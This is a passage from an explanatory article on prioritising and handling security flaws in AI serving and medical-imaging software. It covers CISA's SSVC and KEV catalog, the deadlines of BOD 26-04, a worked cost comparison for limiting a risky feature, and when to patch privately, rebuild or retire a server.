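| Attackers are using it | Attend | Act | Act |

After Amazon's report, an analyst would have rated the MONAI Label flaw "Attend" for a small research project and "Act" for a hospital that depended on the server. Before the report, an analyst who somehow knew about the flaw but not the attacks would probably have chosen "Track" for the research project, even though agents had already used the flaw.

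The tree is also less helpful for a flaw with no patch. SGLang's pickle-filter flaw, CVE-2026-15969, lets an outsider take control without logging in, but there was no known exploitation when CERT/CC published it. If a takeover would have a medium impact on a company, the result would be "Track" or "Track*". The advice for both is to fix the flaw within the usual update schedule, which doesn't help if there is no update to install.

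CISA's guide says that the availability of a fix or workaround does not affect a vulnerability's priority. It also has no "unknown" option, so analysts have to enter their most reasonable assumption, and the result may look more certain than it is. When judging whether attackers could automate exploitation, analysts consider how operators usually deploy the software, but a particular operator's server may be much more or less exposed than is typical.

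SSVC is therefore better for deciding which flaws to examine first than for deciding what to do about them. Operators who use it should also record when they assessed a flaw's exploitation, as CISA recommends, because its status can change overnight.

### What the KEV catalog requires

In 2021, CISA created the KEV catalog and issued a directive requiring federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. The directive did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued the directive now in force, Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04. It binds only federal civilian agencies, though CISA encourages other organisations to adopt its approach.

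The old directive set deadlines according to a flaw's presence in the catalog. The new one also considers whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers can automate the attack and whether they gain total control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that the 16 possible combinations lead to five deadlines:

| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for intruders | Listed in the catalog and gives total control |
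| Three days | Some unlisted flaws, such as one on an exposed system that attackers can automate and that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws and some unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an internal system |
| Next system upgrade | None of the four conditions applies |

Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting three-day deadlines for individual flaws, including MONAI Label's. Taking a system off the internet can extend some deadlines but, according to Tenable, not the deadline for a listed flaw that gives an attacker total control.

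CISA's version of SSVC may rate SGLang's pickle-filter flaw only as "Track", but the directive would set a three-day deadline for the same flaw on a server open to the internet, because it takes the server's exposure into account. This makes the directive more useful to an operator who has no patch.

It is less clear what an agency should do within those three days if no patch exists. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch, and that agencies with special difficulties are told to contact CISA. The catalog entries are more definite. The one for MONAI Label tells agencies to apply the vendor's update or mitigation, and to stop using the product if neither is available, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026).

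FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, lets cloud providers reduce the risk from a flaw instead of removing it completely, as long as attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet.

CISA can add a flaw to the catalog only after it learns of attacks that exploit it. It added the MONAI Label flaw 76 days after the campaign began. Many organisations are also slow to fix listed flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

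CISA hopes agencies will work faster if they can postpone unimportant fixes. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

### A worked decision

Operators can use a simple calculation to weigh a feature's risk against its value to them, a comparison that neither SSVC nor the KEV catalog includes. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

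Suppose the chatbot company uses SGLang and has turned on custom logit processors, which let any customer with a key run code on the server. Five customers use the feature. The company estimates that a break-in would cost $500,000, and compares four options over a year:

- keep the feature open to every customer
- limit it to the five customers who use it, by having the proxy reject anyone else's request that contains a processor
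- disable it and lose some business
- move to vLLM, where only the operator can install processors

The expected loss is the chance of a break-in through this feature multiplied by $500,000.

| Option | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Cost of the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 8% | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Limit | 1% | $5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 |
| Disable | 0% | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
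| Change engine | 0% | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Limiting the feature is the cheapest option. The company has little evidence for its 8% estimate, but the choice doesn't depend much on it. With the other numbers unchanged, keeping the feature open would be cheapest only if the chance were below 2.2%, since 2.2% of $500,000 is $11,000.

The 1% estimate matters more. Limiting the feature costs $6,000 plus the expected loss, so it is cheaper than disabling it only while the expected loss is below $14,000, which is a 2.8% chance of losing $500,000. If the chance is 3%, the company should disable the feature. It should therefore spend its time finding out how well the five customers protect their keys and whether the proxy catches every request that contains a processor.

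At a 1% chance of a break-in, disabling the feature also becomes cheaper if a break-in would cost more than $1.4 million. A small company might disable it well below that figure, because it could not survive the full loss, even though 1% of that loss is a modest sum.

Changing engines looks like poor value for fixing one flaw, but it can spare the company several later decisions. If each comparable flaw cost $11,000 to manage, six would cost $66,000, which is more than the move would cost. vLLM has flaws too, so the company should count only how many more SGLang has.

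### Private patches and request filters

An operator who can't wait for a release can fix their own copy of the software, known as a private fork. MONAI Label's developers had already written the fix, so a research group could have built a fixed version in the four days between the advisory and the release. The group could have used the latest source code, which also included other unreleased changes, or added only the fix to version 0.8.5, though that version dated from 2024 and the fix might have needed changes to work with it.

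A private fork needs an owner to test the patch, reapply it after each upgrade and remove it when an official fix arrives. A scanner that checks version numbers may keep reporting the flaw after it is patched, because the number hasn't changed, and the operator may get used to ignoring its warnings. A patch that the project hasn't reviewed may also be too weak, as SGLang's reviewer found with the first proposed fix for its March flaws.

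A request filter is quicker to set up because the software stays the same. A proxy in front of the server rejects requests that could reach the flaw, but the operator has to know which requests those are. MONAI Label's CVE record mentions only image uploads. Suriq reports that label uploads had the same flaw and that version 0.8.6 also fixed a similar one in uploaded archives, which has no CVE of its own. An operator who filtered only image uploads would have left label and archive uploads exposed.

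Blocking all uploads would have been safer, and users could still have viewed existing scans. Filters that try to recognise a harmful value inside a request are less reliable. For example, SGLang's pickle filter and vLLM's link check could both be bypassed.

### Accepting a risk until a fixed date

Sometimes the sensible choice is to leave a flaw in place for a while. The danger is that a temporary decision becomes permanent because nobody remembers it. A written record with an expiry date prevents this. The chatbot company's record might look like this:

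| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | CVE-2026-7304 in SGLang's custom logit processors |
| Status | No confirmed fix on 5 December 2026 |
| Decision | Limit the feature to five customers |
| Reason | Expected total of $11,000, against $20,000 for disabling it |
| Protection in place | The proxy rejects other customers' processors, and the engine holds no storage key |
| Person responsible | The manager whose budget would pay for a break-in |
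| Expiry date | 5 March 2027 |
| Reasons to review it sooner | A reported attack, a KEV listing, an official fix, or a change in who can reach the server |

On the expiry date, the feature should turn off automatically unless the manager renews the decision. If the record only triggers a reminder, a busy team can ignore it and the feature will stay on.

The person who accepts the risk should be someone who would bear the loss. An engineer under pressure to keep the service running may accept a risk to customers' data that the company's managers would have refused. The record should also include the assumption that could change the decision, here the 1% chance, so that reviewers know what to check.

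### When to rebuild a server

Closing a port or installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. BOD 26-04 therefore requires agencies to check for intruders when a listed flaw gives an attacker total control. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out CISA's suggested timetable, which starts when a flaw enters the catalog. Within 24 hours, an affected agency saves evidence, starting with the contents of memory, and only then installs critical patches. It starts analysing the evidence on the second day and finishes a report by the end of the third day.

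A machine loses the contents of its memory when it is switched off, so an operator who patches and restarts a server before copying the memory may destroy the only evidence of an attack. If they need to stop an attack first, they can cut the server's network connections and leave it running.

Some advisories list signs of an attack that operators can check for. For MONAI Label, Networks Asia recommends checking for unexpected files outside the storage folder. CERT/CC's July notice about SGLang lists no signs of an attack. Even with a good list, finding no such signs doesn't prove that a server is clean, because an intruder with root access can delete files and alter logs.

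If outsiders could reach the flawed feature and the logs can't rule out an attack, rebuilding the server is safer. The operator sets up a new machine from trusted installation files and applies the restrictions before connecting it to the network. The operator should also revoke every credential the old server held, since a stolen key still works after the rebuild. Restoring a full backup from the period when the server was exposed could bring back an intruder's files. For MONAI Label, the earliest known attack was on 8 September, but someone else could have found the flaw before then.

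A serving engine is often easier to rebuild than other servers, because the operator can download the weights again and compare them with a trusted copy. A MONAI Label server, by contrast, may hold months of labelling work that exists nowhere else. Its operators have to copy that work to the new server as plain data and check a sample for tampering, because an attacker who could write files to the old server could also have changed the labels.

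### When to retire the software

A long gap between releases doesn't prove that a project has been abandoned. MONAI Label had no release between 2024 and 22 November 2026, then fixed several serious flaws within four days. Operators should look for signs that someone can still maintain the project, such as replies to code proposals or recent changes to the source code.

Retirement makes sense if the maintainers have refused to fix a flaw, the operator can't isolate the affected part, and other software can do the job. vLLM's old V0 engine is an easy case because its maintainers will not repair the flaw and already provide a replacement. A research program that one laboratory depends on is harder to give up, but the laboratory could keep it on a machine without a network connection and move files in and out by hand.

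It helps to decide the conditions in advance. For example, an operator might decide to replace an engine if a critical flaw still has no fix when the risk acceptance is due for its second renewal. Without such a rule, each renewal can look like less trouble than replacing the engine, even if the renewals together are more.

Switching off the main server may leave other copies running. Suriq notes that research groups often start MONAI Label on a GPU workstation or a cloud machine outside the central IT department's patching schedule. The operator has to find those copies, revoke their credentials, and delete the container images and start scripts. Otherwise, someone may start the old version again.
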